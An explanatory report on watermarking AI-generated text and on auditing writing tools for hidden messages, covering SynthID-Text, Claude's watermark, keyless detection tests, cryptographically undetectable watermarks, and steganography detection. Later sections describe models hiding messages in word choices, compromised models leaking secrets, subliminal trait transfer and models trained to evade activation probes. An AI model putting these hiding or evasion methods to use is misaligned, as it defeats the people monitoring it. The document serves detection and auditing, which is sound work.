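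The key holder recomputes every split and counts the green words. A human-written 200-word text should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2. The method is easy to analyse, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, but it changes the model's word probabilities, and a large δ makes the writing worse.

### How SynthID-Text works

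Google DeepMind published a gentler method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024 and uses it in Gemini. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes its steps. For each new word, the tool hashes the key together with the last few words to get a seed. It uses the seed to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. It then draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each match, the candidate with the higher score for that round wins, and a coin flip settles ties.

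Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and" and the tournament has two rounds, which takes four candidates. The tool draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In the first round, "grey" scores 0 and loses to "overcast" and "windy", which each score 1. In the second round, "overcast" scores 1 and "windy" scores 0, so the tool writes "overcast". A tournament of *m* rounds needs 2^*m* candidates, but software can compute each word's chance of winning without drawing them all. If the model gives one word a probability close to 1, that word fills almost every place in the draw and wins whatever its scores are.

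The detector recomputes the scores of the words in the finished text and averages them over all *T* words and *m* rounds. In an unmarked text each score is a fair coin flip, so the average should be close to ½. Tournament winners tend to have higher scores. The z-score is

z = (average score − ½) ÷ √(1/(4*mT*)).

The excess depends on how much choice the model had. When two different candidates meet, the winner's score is 1 unless both have 0, so it averages ¾. When a word meets itself, the average is ½. If *C* is the probability that the two candidates are the same word, the expected score is (3 − *C*)/4, which is 0.625 for two equally likely words and ½ for a word with no alternative.

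For a text of 400 words and a tournament of 30 rounds, the detector averages 12,000 scores, and that average has a standard deviation of 0.0046. An average of 0.52 gives a z-score of 4.4, which about one in 170,000 unmarked texts would reach.

Suppose the tool only proofread the text and chose ten of the 400 words. If those ten average 0.52 and the rest average 0.5, the z-score for the whole text is 0.11, which is too low to reveal the watermark. An auditor with the key and both the original and edited texts could score only the ten changed words and would get 0.69. Getting back to 4.4 by pooling documents would take 1,600 edited texts without the originals, or 40 with them.

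Omidi and colleagues proved that, with the plain average, adding rounds improves detection at first and then weakens it. In late rounds the surviving candidates are all copies of one word, so their scores are random and dilute the evidence. A Bayesian score, which compares how probable the observed scores are with and without a watermark, avoids the decline but takes more computation. With that score and 30 rounds, DeepMind's detector caught 85 per cent of marked 400-token texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unmarked ones. The best earlier method caught 73 per cent.

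SynthID-Text also chooses a word without the watermark if the run of words just before it has already appeared in the response. Otherwise, the same run would tilt the choice towards the same words every time it came up.

### Claude's watermark and the dispute over it

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026) says that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which the company adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. The text contains no hidden characters. The key and the preceding few words replace the ordinary random number generator. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with moves taken from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of from a die. The moves are just as unpredictable, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from.

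According to Anthropic, neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. The company also says the mark is weak in short passages and factual ones, because both offer too few word choices. For example, only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few to detect. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. The detector therefore cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models and opened the detector to selected organisations.

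John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected two days after the explanation appeared. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but it is a different sentence. Gruber accepts that speed and cost limit how well a model can write, because those limits serve the user, but he objects to choosing a word to leave a trace because that does not serve the user.

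Anthropic had already said that the watermark makes no practical difference to quality. It cited DeepMind's trial on live Gemini traffic, which found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a controlled study in which raters compared answers side by side and saw no difference. Ratings of whole answers are a coarse test of an objection about single words. Anthropic has a better argument, which is that Claude also settles close choices with a random number when there is no watermark, so it would still write "leaped" in some drafts and "jumped" in others. A tool that picked the best word at every point, as Gruber wants, would make no random choices that this kind of watermark could use.

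Gruber is right that the key affects particular sentences. Such schemes usually guarantee that word probabilities stay the same on average over all possible keys, but a company uses only one key or a few. As Han and Hashimoto point out, a fixed key does shift the probabilities in any given place, and a detector depends on that shift. The shift is unrelated to meaning, so it does not make the writing favour any view.

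### Why counting words finds nothing

Suppose that a tool is equally likely to write "begin" or "start", and that its tournament has a single round. After one run of preceding words, "begin" has a score of 1 and "start" has 0. "Begin" then wins unless both candidates are "start", so its probability rises to 75 per cent. After another run the scores are reversed and its probability falls to 25 per cent. Half of all runs give the two words equal scores and leave the probability at 50 per cent. The average over all runs is

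¼ × 75% + ¼ × 25% + ½ × 50% = 50%.

An auditor who counts the two words across thousands of ordinary documents will find them equally common, just as in unmarked text. Pooling documents reveals a steady bias of two percentage points, but here it combines large biases in opposite directions, which cancel. The auditor could instead group the choices by the preceding four words, but ordinary prose seldom repeats the same four words before the same choice.

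An auditor who can query the tool can repeat the same context many times. If "begin" has a 75 per cent chance of following a particular run of words, it should appear about 75 times in 100 attempts, which is five standard deviations above the 50 expected from an even chance. This does not prove there is a watermark, because an unmarked model might also prefer "begin" after those words. The auditor still needs a way to distinguish a preference caused by the key from one caused by the language.

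### Repeating the context

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that doesn't need the key. The ETH Zurich group asked a model to complete sentences such as "I bought 3 3 3 3" with a random word from a list of four fruits. They collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten opening phrases and nine digits. A watermark that depends only on the last few words would be affected by the digits but not by the opening phrase. If it makes the tool favour "mangoes" after a run of 3s, it should do so whether the sentence began "I bought" or "I ate".

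The researchers put the results in a grid with a row for each opening phrase and a column for each digit. In each cell, they converted the share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit to log-odds, then flagged cells that were unusually high or low for their row. Their statistic is the number of flags in the same direction in the most affected column, minus the number in the least affected. They shuffled the grid 10,000 times to find how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

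The test detected green-list watermarks in nearly all settings across seven open models, for less than $3 a run at late-2024 prices. It was less reliable for a few combinations of model and setting. For example, it detected the weakest watermark in 54 per cent of runs on the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Switching the watermark off for every second query did not defeat the test. Rotating among three keys did not defeat it either, because the average of three biases is seldom zero.

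Some other watermarks need a different test, which counts the distinct responses to a repeated prompt. In one family, the model generates each response from one of a fixed number of key positions, so the same prompt can produce only that many different responses. With 256 positions, 1,000 queries with the same prompt should return about 251 distinct texts, whereas an unmarked model would return 1,000.

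The grid test also detected SynthID-Text on a local copy of Google's Gemma model, with a median p-value of 0.000 in 100 runs. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) explains why the auditor must also work out the exact context length for this watermark. If the watermark uses the previous four tokens as context and the sentence contains five 3s, the run "3 3 3 3" has already occurred by the time the model picks a fruit. SynthID-Text does not mark repeats, so the watermark is off for the choice the auditor is measuring.

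The tests found no evidence of a watermark in the commercial models GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the companies had said that these models carried one, so the results could not show whether the method works on a commercial system.

### An audit of Claude without the key

Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked made a more demanding trial possible. In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the ETH Zurich test on the model and found no watermark (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026).

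An experiment with a small open model showed how this could happen. The test easily detected the watermark when the model used the standard SynthID-Text code. Desyatirikov then changed only the rule against marking repeats, so that it also counted words in the user's prompt. The digits appear in the prompt, so the model's copy of them now counted as a repeat, and the fruit after them came out unmarked. The watermark still worked elsewhere, but the test could not detect it. It is unknown whether Claude's software does this. If it does, a correction that follows several words copied from the user's draft would carry no mark, and light edits would hold even less evidence than the number of corrections suggests.

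Two attempts to repair the test failed. When the digits were described in words ("twelve copies of digit 3"), even an unmarked model showed a link between digits and fruits. Asking for two lines and comparing the choices gave a false positive on Claude Haiku 4.5 before it was marked. The Claude models avoided naming the same fruit twice, and a small difference in the instructions had already changed their first choice. Fable chose bananas on the first line in 42 per cent of answers with one wording and 13 per cent with the other.

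The final version showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so that the model had to compose the context itself. The nine numbers differed only in their last digit. Desyatirikov measured how far the share of the model's favourite fruit moved between the digits, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
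| Fable 5.1 | 0.57 (marked) | not repeated |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 (unmarked) | 0.47 (marked) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 (unmarked) | 0.13 (marked) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 0.48 (marked) |
| Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 0.39 (marked) |

The September result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. It looked positive, but Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, more often for some final digits than for others, and selective refusals could create a pattern by themselves. A large shift alone also proves little, because an unmarked open model produced a shift of 0.59 on the same test.

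The best evidence came from Sonnet 5, which Anthropic added to its list of marked models between September and November. The same prompts now produced a shift almost as large as Fable's, with no refusals, and largely the same digits raised or lowered the favourite fruit in both models (a correlation of 0.86). A natural preference for certain digits would not be expected to appear in an existing model within two months and match another model's pattern, but a shared key would explain both. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed after Anthropic listed it as marked, which is still unexplained. Anthropic warns that this model may not carry the mark reliably at non-default sampling settings, but the audit used the defaults.

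An auditor learns most by comparing the same model before and after a change, but a user of a finished product seldom has both versions. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because one undisclosed detail of the software can make the test miss a watermark.

### Comparing marked and unmarked samples

An auditor can compare text with and without the watermark if the provider supplies a switch that turns it on and off. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents TTP-Detect, a system designed for this arrangement. The auditor never sees the key or learns which watermarking method the provider uses.

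The auditor first collects marked and unmarked continuations of 6,000 short passages and trains a small language model to distinguish them. To check a suspect text, the auditor prompts the provider's model with the text's first 50 tokens and collects 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. The auditor then measures which group the text resembles more, using its nearest neighbours in the small model's internal representation, its distance from each group as a whole, and how predictable its words are to another model. A weighted combination of these measurements gives the verdict.

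Wang and colleagues report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Watermark | News-like web text | Long-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.998–0.999 | 0.993–0.999 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.938–0.957 | 0.896–0.924 |
| "Unbiased" watermark | 0.911–0.920 | 0.826–0.838 |

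Each range covers two open models. The schemes in the last two rows preserve the model's word probabilities on average over keys, which made them harder to detect but still detectable. All the marked samples came from one key, so the trained model could learn some of the shifts that this key causes. At the reported threshold for one of the open models, the system caught 86.5 per cent of SynthID-marked web texts and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of unmarked ones. That false positive rate is too high for an accusation based on one text, but an auditor could pool the scores of many texts.

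The texts were continuations in which the model chose every word, so the results provide little evidence about proofreading. The comparison also requires a switch that turns off every hidden signal. If the switch turned off a declared watermark but left an undeclared message running, both reference groups would contain the message, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Watermarks that no practical test can find

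In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark that no practical test can detect without the key, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their definition, an auditor can send any prompts to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version, and can use earlier answers to choose later prompts. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can identify the second system with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows.

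The design removes the repetition that the ETH Zurich test needs. The tool writes normally until the surprise of the text it has produced, −log₂ of the text's probability, is high enough. It then uses that block with the key as the seed for the text that follows. A block with 128 bits of surprise has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of recurring on any one attempt. Forcing the model to copy a fixed phrase does not help the auditor, because copied words have a probability close to one and add almost no surprise.

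Gloaguen and colleagues tried the idea on a simpler watermark, switching it on only after sufficiently surprising words. Raising the threshold weakened their keyless test faster than it weakened the watermark. In 2024 they considered the original design not yet practical, mainly because it generated text slowly. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents an efficient scheme and a separate theoretical construction with a formal guarantee of undetectability.

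The same cryptography can hide a full message. Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, extended the watermark to carry any content and proved that it remains undetectable without the key. In a demonstration, the open model Llama 2 wrote an anonymous email from a student asking a professor for an easier exam. The email secretly contained the user's initials, "OZ". The tool cannot always write the word that would encode the next bit, but it can check which word it wrote and use an error-correcting code to repair mistakes as it goes. The receiver needs only the key and the finished text, not the prompt. Zamir notes that even a model running offline could leak internal information this way to people who later see its responses.

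The hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the response, but it does not survive much editing. The scheme can hide a message only if the response contains surprise at least on the order of the key length. A page the tool has rewritten could contain that much, but ten comma corrections would be too few.

### Enough evidence, but no way to search it

These schemes protect the watermark computationally. Han and Hashimoto note that marked and unmarked texts are indistinguishable only to people without the key, so a large collection of texts can contain plenty of evidence that they can't use.

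Suppose a secret key marks one of two options at every free choice, and the tool picks the marked option 52 per cent of the time. To anyone without the key, the marks look random, and each option still appears half the time. To someone testing the right key, each choice gives as much evidence as a plain 52 per cent bias, 0.0008 nats or about 0.00115 bits. Identifying a 128-bit key takes 128 bits of evidence, or about 110,000 choices, which is 11,000 documents at ten choices each. The true key would then have an expected z-score of about 13. There are 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys, but the chance that any of the wrong ones scores that high is about 3 per cent. An auditor would want a somewhat larger sample, because the true key's score also varies.

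The auditor would still have to find the key. A billion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try every possible key. More documents would make the right key easier to recognize, but they would not shorten the search. The auditor could find the key faster only if the cryptography had a flaw, the key had leaked, or the key was easy to guess.

### A declared mark and an undeclared message

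A yes-or-no watermark can be made to carry more information with little change. If a company has 1,024 keys and picks one for each text, the choice of key conveys ten bits, which could identify the user. The company can try every key on a published text to see which one fits. It could also run 20 rounds of a 30-round tournament with a common key and the other ten with a key specific to the user. The public detector would use the common key and correctly report that the tool had marked the text, while the other ten rounds would look random to anyone without the user-specific key.

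A keyless test cannot easily distinguish these arrangements from an ordinary watermark, because all of them produce preferences that change with the preceding words. Where contexts can repeat, an auditor could run the same grid test from several accounts. The pattern of preferences should be the same for accounts that share a key and differ otherwise. This test would miss a key that changes with the date or the subject of the text unless the auditor also varied those, and it would find nothing if the tool used a scheme like Zamir's.

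There is no evidence that Claude's watermark carries anything beyond what Anthropic has declared. Anthropic says the mark contains no user identity, but that claim is about its keys and software, and outsiders cannot confirm it from the text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, argue that when nobody outside the company can check such a mark, users have good reason to assume the worst about it.

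## Searching for a message when the code is unknown

An auditor who suspects an undeclared message usually has neither the key nor a description of the hiding method. The keyless watermark tests worked because researchers knew roughly how the watermark chose words. Without that knowledge, an auditor can compare the tool's wording with a trusted tool's, train a classifier on known examples of hidden messages, check whether some reader gets information from the text that it doesn't openly state, or examine the model's internal calculations. These approaches differ mainly in what the auditor must already have.

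### Comparing the tool with a trusted one

The least demanding comparison needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect tool and to a reference, such as a trusted model or an earlier version of the tool, and applies a two-sample test. The test calculates how often two sets of samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed such tests for people who use a language model through an online service and want to know whether the service is running the model it advertises. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the method measures the similarity of two texts by comparing them position by position, character by character or token by token. It then combines three averages:

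difference = (similarity within set 1) + (similarity within set 2) − 2 × (similarity across the sets).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected difference is zero. Suppose the reference writes "begin" nine times in ten and "start" otherwise, while the suspect tool uses each word half the time. Two reference choices match with probability 0.82, two suspect choices match with probability 0.50, and a reference choice matches a suspect choice with probability 0.50. The expected difference is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

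Counting matches position by position can miss a pattern in how words are combined. Suppose an honest tool chooses between "begin" and "start", and separately between "help" and "assist", with even odds. A suspect tool always combines "begin" with "help" and "start" with "assist". Each word still appears half the time, so the expected difference is zero. Counting only matches of the whole pair would give an expected difference of 0.25, but an auditor without the code doesn't know which combinations to score. Long combinations rarely repeat, so scoring all of them would take far more samples.

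If the auditor can run the reference model and read its word probabilities, they can also use a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues (2025). For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the suspect tool and typically 100 from the reference model, then scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its words. If the two models are the same, the suspect answer's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the reference scores. Both tests compare distributions, so neither can detect a perfectly secure message, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

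Before-and-after pairs let the auditor run the reference tool on the user's own drafts, which cancels out differences in style and subject, so the comparison needs far fewer word choices. Suppose an honest tool uses "assist" rather than "help" 90 per cent of the time in formal drafts and 10 per cent in informal ones, and half the drafts are of each kind. The suspect tool uses "assist" two percentage points more often in both. To reach an expected z-score of 5, the auditor needs about 31,250 choices from each tool if the tools edit different drafts, but only about 11,250 from each if they edit the same ones. If the auditor also runs the reference tool many times on each draft to measure its rate there precisely, about 5,600 choices from the suspect tool are enough.

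The test will find no difference if the earlier version of the tool used as the reference already hid the same message. If the test does find a difference, the cause could be an ordinary update or a change of hardware. Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, ran the same open models on two types of Nvidia chip and found that 0.8 to 1.4 per cent of the probability at each token moved from some words to others. The probabilities were not exactly equal at any position. Fleshman also showed that an auditor who pools enough comments can distinguish those written by a high-precision copy of a model from those written by a standard copy. A sensitive enough test will therefore flag changes unrelated to any message.

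Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, raise a more basic problem. To assemble a reference set of innocent texts, an auditor must already know which texts are innocent, which is what the audit is meant to determine. They were writing about the step-by-step reasoning that models produce before answering, where normal style varies widely between models. Writing tools are a somewhat easier case because several products do the same job, but any two will still differ in style for innocent reasons.

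### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that the auditor has labelled as containing or not containing a hidden message, then scores each new text. Once trained, it may not need access to the tool.

Research on classifiers that detect hidden messages has fallen behind research on hiding them. The survey by Yan and colleagues covers 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods. Most of the methods that hide messages in generated text can work with large language models, but the survey lists only five detection methods that can be adapted to them. Researchers usually test on film reviews, tweets and news. The survey also lists unrealistic security evaluations and the lack of shared benchmarks among the field's open problems.

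Detection accuracy depends heavily on the hiding method. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, trained a version of Llama 2 as a classifier and tested it on balanced sets, where guessing scores 50 per cent. It was right 92 to 99 per cent of the time on an older hiding method and 69 to 84 per cent on one built on a large language model. A 2019 classifier scored 51 to 60 per cent on the newer method. When the researchers mixed texts in which the newer method had hidden different amounts of data, the best accuracy was about 68 per cent.

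Classifiers do badly on unfamiliar methods because different methods leave different traces. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. Ordinary news sentences averaged 254. Sentences with a hidden message averaged 110 under Huffman coding, which gives probable words short codes, and 242 under arithmetic coding, which follows the model's probabilities more closely. A classifier that had learned to flag unusually predictable text would catch the Huffman sentences and miss most of the arithmetic-coded ones.

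Bai and colleagues conclude that existing classifiers need a large labelled collection of texts made with the hiding method and an exact picture of normal text in the same setting. An auditor who doesn't know the code has no such collection. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a mixture of sources to use as a classifier, and it did better on most unfamiliar kinds of text than earlier classifiers trained on those kinds. They attribute this to its ability to judge whether a text is fluent and makes sense. That ability helps less against a tool whose edits are all fluent and sensible.

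In November 2026, Fleshman tested a hiding scheme designed to preserve the model's word probabilities. Three open models each wrote 2,000 comments on news articles with a hidden message and 2,000 without. The strongest of four text classifiers had an area under the curve between 0.498 and 0.507 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing. As a check, Fleshman tried the same classifiers on a deliberately crude form of arithmetic coding, with only 200 texts of each kind. The strongest reached 0.515 to 0.585, so it had limited power even against a flawed scheme.

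Fleshman then gave other classifiers much better information, including the probability that the sender's own model had assigned to each word. They detected the crude scheme in all three models, with an area of up to 0.67, but scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the secure one.

Weak scores like these can still be useful when pooled. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an area of 0.67 means the two groups' average scores are 0.62 standard deviations apart. An auditor who averaged the scores of about 65 texts would then expect a z-score of 5. With an area of 0.585, the auditor would need about 270 texts.

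### Rounding errors in schemes proved secure

Proofs of security usually describe an ideal calculation that software only approximates. In arithmetic coding, each possible next word gets a stretch of a number line in proportion to its probability, and the secret bits determine a point on the line. With 12-bit precision, the line has 4,096 points. A word with a probability of one in a million should get 0.004 of a point, which the program must round to zero or one, so the word either never appears or appears 244 times too often.

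Cao, Wang and Hu turned this into a test in 2026. An auditor who has the sender's model counts the words that the model considers extremely improbable and compares the total with what honest sampling should produce. According to Fleshman, the test detected both arithmetic coding and Meteor, a scheme with a published security proof. Fleshman repeated it on about 880,000 tokens each of honest text and text from the new scheme, and on samples from cruder coders. In these z-scores, a positive number means too few rare words and a negative number means too many:

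| How the program chose words | Rarer than 1 in 65,536 | Rarer than 1 in 17 million | Rarer than 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling, no message | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Fleshman's scheme | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The crudest coder stands out at every threshold. But the test also flagged the first row, which contains no message, because the standard sampling function adds up probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic and picks the very rarest words less often than it should. An auditor who compared this output with the mathematical ideal, instead of with the output of ordinary software that hides nothing, would have wrongly reported a hidden message with a z-score of 6.4.

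A sender can avoid detection by using more precise arithmetic, as the second row shows. The test also needs a lot of text. Fleshman expected only about 74 words in the whole honest sample to fall below the one-in-17-million threshold. A proofreading tool that chooses ten words per document would need 88,000 documents to produce a sample as large as the honest one.

### Comparing readers with and without the code

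Anwar and colleagues propose to measure a message by its effect. People hide messages so that a receiver can do something with them, and a receiver who can read the message should perform better with the text than an equally able reader who cannot. They call the second reader the sentinel. The auditor gives both of them a task, with and without the text, and scores the results. The steganographic gap is

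gap = (receiver's score with the text − score without it) − (sentinel's score with the text − score without it).

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's gain. It is 0 if the text helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

In one experiment, the researchers trained language models to track a coin through a series of flips and write out their reasoning. One model reasoned in plain words. A second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third alternated between "Sun" and "East" for heads and between "Moon" and "West" for tails. They then gave each model's reasoning to the others and asked for the coin's final state. The third model's accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when it read its own reasoning. With the plain-word model as sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92, so the plain-word model gained only about four points from the same text. With the Sun-and-Moon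 model as sentinel, the gap was 0.29. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero.

The sentinel must closely match the receiver in everything but knowledge of the code. In another experiment, a smaller model used as the sentinel produced a negative gap on lightly encoded text. It was worse at the task to begin with, so the readable parts of the text helped it more than they helped the receiver.

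The measure can also miss a slant in a tool's edits, so a gap of zero does not rule one out. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The same model then predicted the loan decision from its summary and was correct about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a rule based on income and expenses. An untrained copy of the model did just as well from the summaries, because it could read the tone without training. The gap was zero for guessing the nationality and negative for predicting the decision.

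Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The auditor must be able to replay the text to both readers and observe their responses without real-world consequences, and must choose a task that the message affects soon enough to measure. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. When the researchers scrambled the words of a mathematical argument but left the numerals alone, the gap was near zero for solving the problem and large for spotting remarks about being tested.

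In those experiments, the receiver was the model itself or another model the researchers had trained, so they could run it as often as they liked. But the receiver of a message hidden in edited documents could be anyone with the key. An auditor who can't identify the receiver has to try stand-ins, such as another copy of the tool, and guess what they would do with the message.

A poor stand-in can miss almost everything. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three commercial models hide short messages in ordinary answers, then asked them to read the messages back. Some texts used the lengths of the words, with an odd number of letters for 1 and an even number for 0. Eight words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters spell 01110011, which is the computer code for "s". All three models received the same 158 texts of this kind, along with the general encoding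 rule:

| Model reading the texts | Messages recovered out of 158 |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 157 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 |

Gemini had written 153 of the texts. An auditor who used Claude as the stand-in would have concluded that they were nearly all innocent.

The rule required the models to encode the message in binary but did not specify word lengths. Among 7,200 texts, Tailor and colleagues found 706 that carried the message in patterns of word length or initial letters that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of them. The same procedures found no matches in 1,500 texts that the researchers paired with unrelated messages. But the procedures can detect only the patterns included in them, and the researchers added several after looking at the texts. The researchers also knew each message, which an auditor would not.

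Even a successful reading of a hidden message needs checking. The researchers altered 58 texts so that the message in each changed by a single character. Gemini gave the old message in 44 cases and the new one in four, so it was not simply decoding the text.

### Patterns that affect models trained on the text

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a text has an effect although inspection finds nothing in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. The experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and has it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on these numbers sometimes acquires the trait, even though the data never mentions it. For example, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked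 for its favourite animal.

In the best-known example, the teacher's favourite animal was the owl. The student named owls about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in an open Qwen model. Another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

The main condition is that the teacher and student must start from the same base model, or one very close to it. When Cloud and colleagues used a student with a different base, the trait did not carry over. Unlike an ordinary message, the pattern doesn't require anyone to choose a code, and it has meaning only for a model whose weights closely resemble the teacher's. An auditor who trained the wrong student would find nothing, just as one who used the wrong stand-in for a receiver would. The effect may also depend on how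 the student learns. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning, in its title, to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

An auditor could train one copy of a model on the tool's edited documents and another on edits from a reference tool, then compare their behaviour. They would have to guess the right base model, and also the right question, because nothing in the text would lead them to ask about owls. In the original experiments, the teacher model wrote all the data, whereas a proofreading tool chooses only a few words per page. The results therefore do not show that light edits could pass on a trait.

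Anthropic has used a related test on its own models' reasoning. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the company has another model paraphrase the reasoning, then trains the base model on both the original and the paraphrased versions. If the original works better, it may contain something that the paraphrase removed. Neither result is conclusive. The original may work better only because the paraphrase dropped a genuine step in the argument. The two versions may also work equally well even though the original contains a code, because the paraphrase left the code intact or the newly trained model failed to learn it.

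### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the model itself can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, tested this on models secretly trained to leak information. In their scenario, an organisation runs an open model inside a closed network and publishes some of what it writes. The compromised model takes a secret from its prompt and encodes it in its choice of words, so an outsider with the key can read the secret.

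They argue that comparing outputs with those of the original model is of little use here, because any further training shifts a model's word choices. In one calculation, a model gives its favourite word a probability of 50 per cent and its second choice 30 per cent. To make the second word the favourite, training need only bring both to about 40 per cent, a shift with a relative entropy of 0.026 nats. From this they suggest that a model could hide as many as ten bits per word within the normal range of change. This estimate favours the sender, because ten bits require splitting the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the calculation assumes that the right group always contains the model's second choice. Their experiments are better evidence. The compromised models hid one bit per token, and most stayed within the range of change that heavy retraining normally causes.

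The detection method uses probes, simple formulas fitted to predict one thing from a model's activations. The researchers placed a different four-letter secret in each of 1,000 prompts, recorded the activations as the model wrote, and fitted probes to recover the secret. They then did the same with the original model. Unlike a model that is only summarising a passage, a model that is encoding the secret needs to keep it in an accessible form while it chooses words.

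One kind of probe predicts each hidden bit. At the final layer, it was 95 to 100 per cent accurate in most of the compromised models, compared with about 60 per cent in the originals. But to fit this probe, an auditor has to know which words stand for 0 and which for 1.

A second kind of probe requires no knowledge of the code. It tries to recover the numbers the model uses to represent the secret's letters. The researchers scored it by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. In one Llama model, the score rose from 0.18 before the secret training to 0.51 afterwards. The probe usually worked even when they scrambled the encoding so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. It failed in that test on one model, a fully retrained Ministral, where it scored 0.22, compared with 0.25 on the original model.

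In *Now You (Still) See Me*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) built five compromised models and tested each with a linear probe and a small neural network. To limit false alarms, they flagged a model only if its score was abnormally high at every layer they tracked. The linear probe missed one model and the neural network missed another, but together they caught all five. The researchers then trained models specifically to evade probes. These models escaped both, but they became detectable again when the test prompts had a fixed sentence template and little freedom of wording.

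Like the steganographic gap, probes are limited because the auditor must decide in advance what to look for. A probe fitted to four-letter secrets in a prompt might not reveal a tool that encodes the user's identity or the subject of a document. It could also miss a tool that starts leaking only when an unknown trigger appears in the draft.

The method requires access to the model's activations, a clean original for comparison and the ability to run many test prompts. A customer who uses a commercial writing tool over the internet cannot see the activations and would need the vendor's help. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can do the whole test itself.

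## Measuring a consistent slant across edits

A slant has to change something ordinary readers can perceive, so an auditor can measure it without the key needed to read a hidden message. The auditor can ask almost any competent reader what a text seems to argue before and after the edit, or train a program to make the same judgement.

### The paired audit

The auditor scores the opinion in the user's draft (*x*) and in the edited version (*y*) from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edit shifted the opinion by β = *y* − *x*. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to nine language models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. In one example, a wry post about being called ugly for wanting a better world, tagged "#feminist", scored 0.704. A Llama model rewrote it as a proud declaration of support for equality, which scored 0.965, so β was 0.261.

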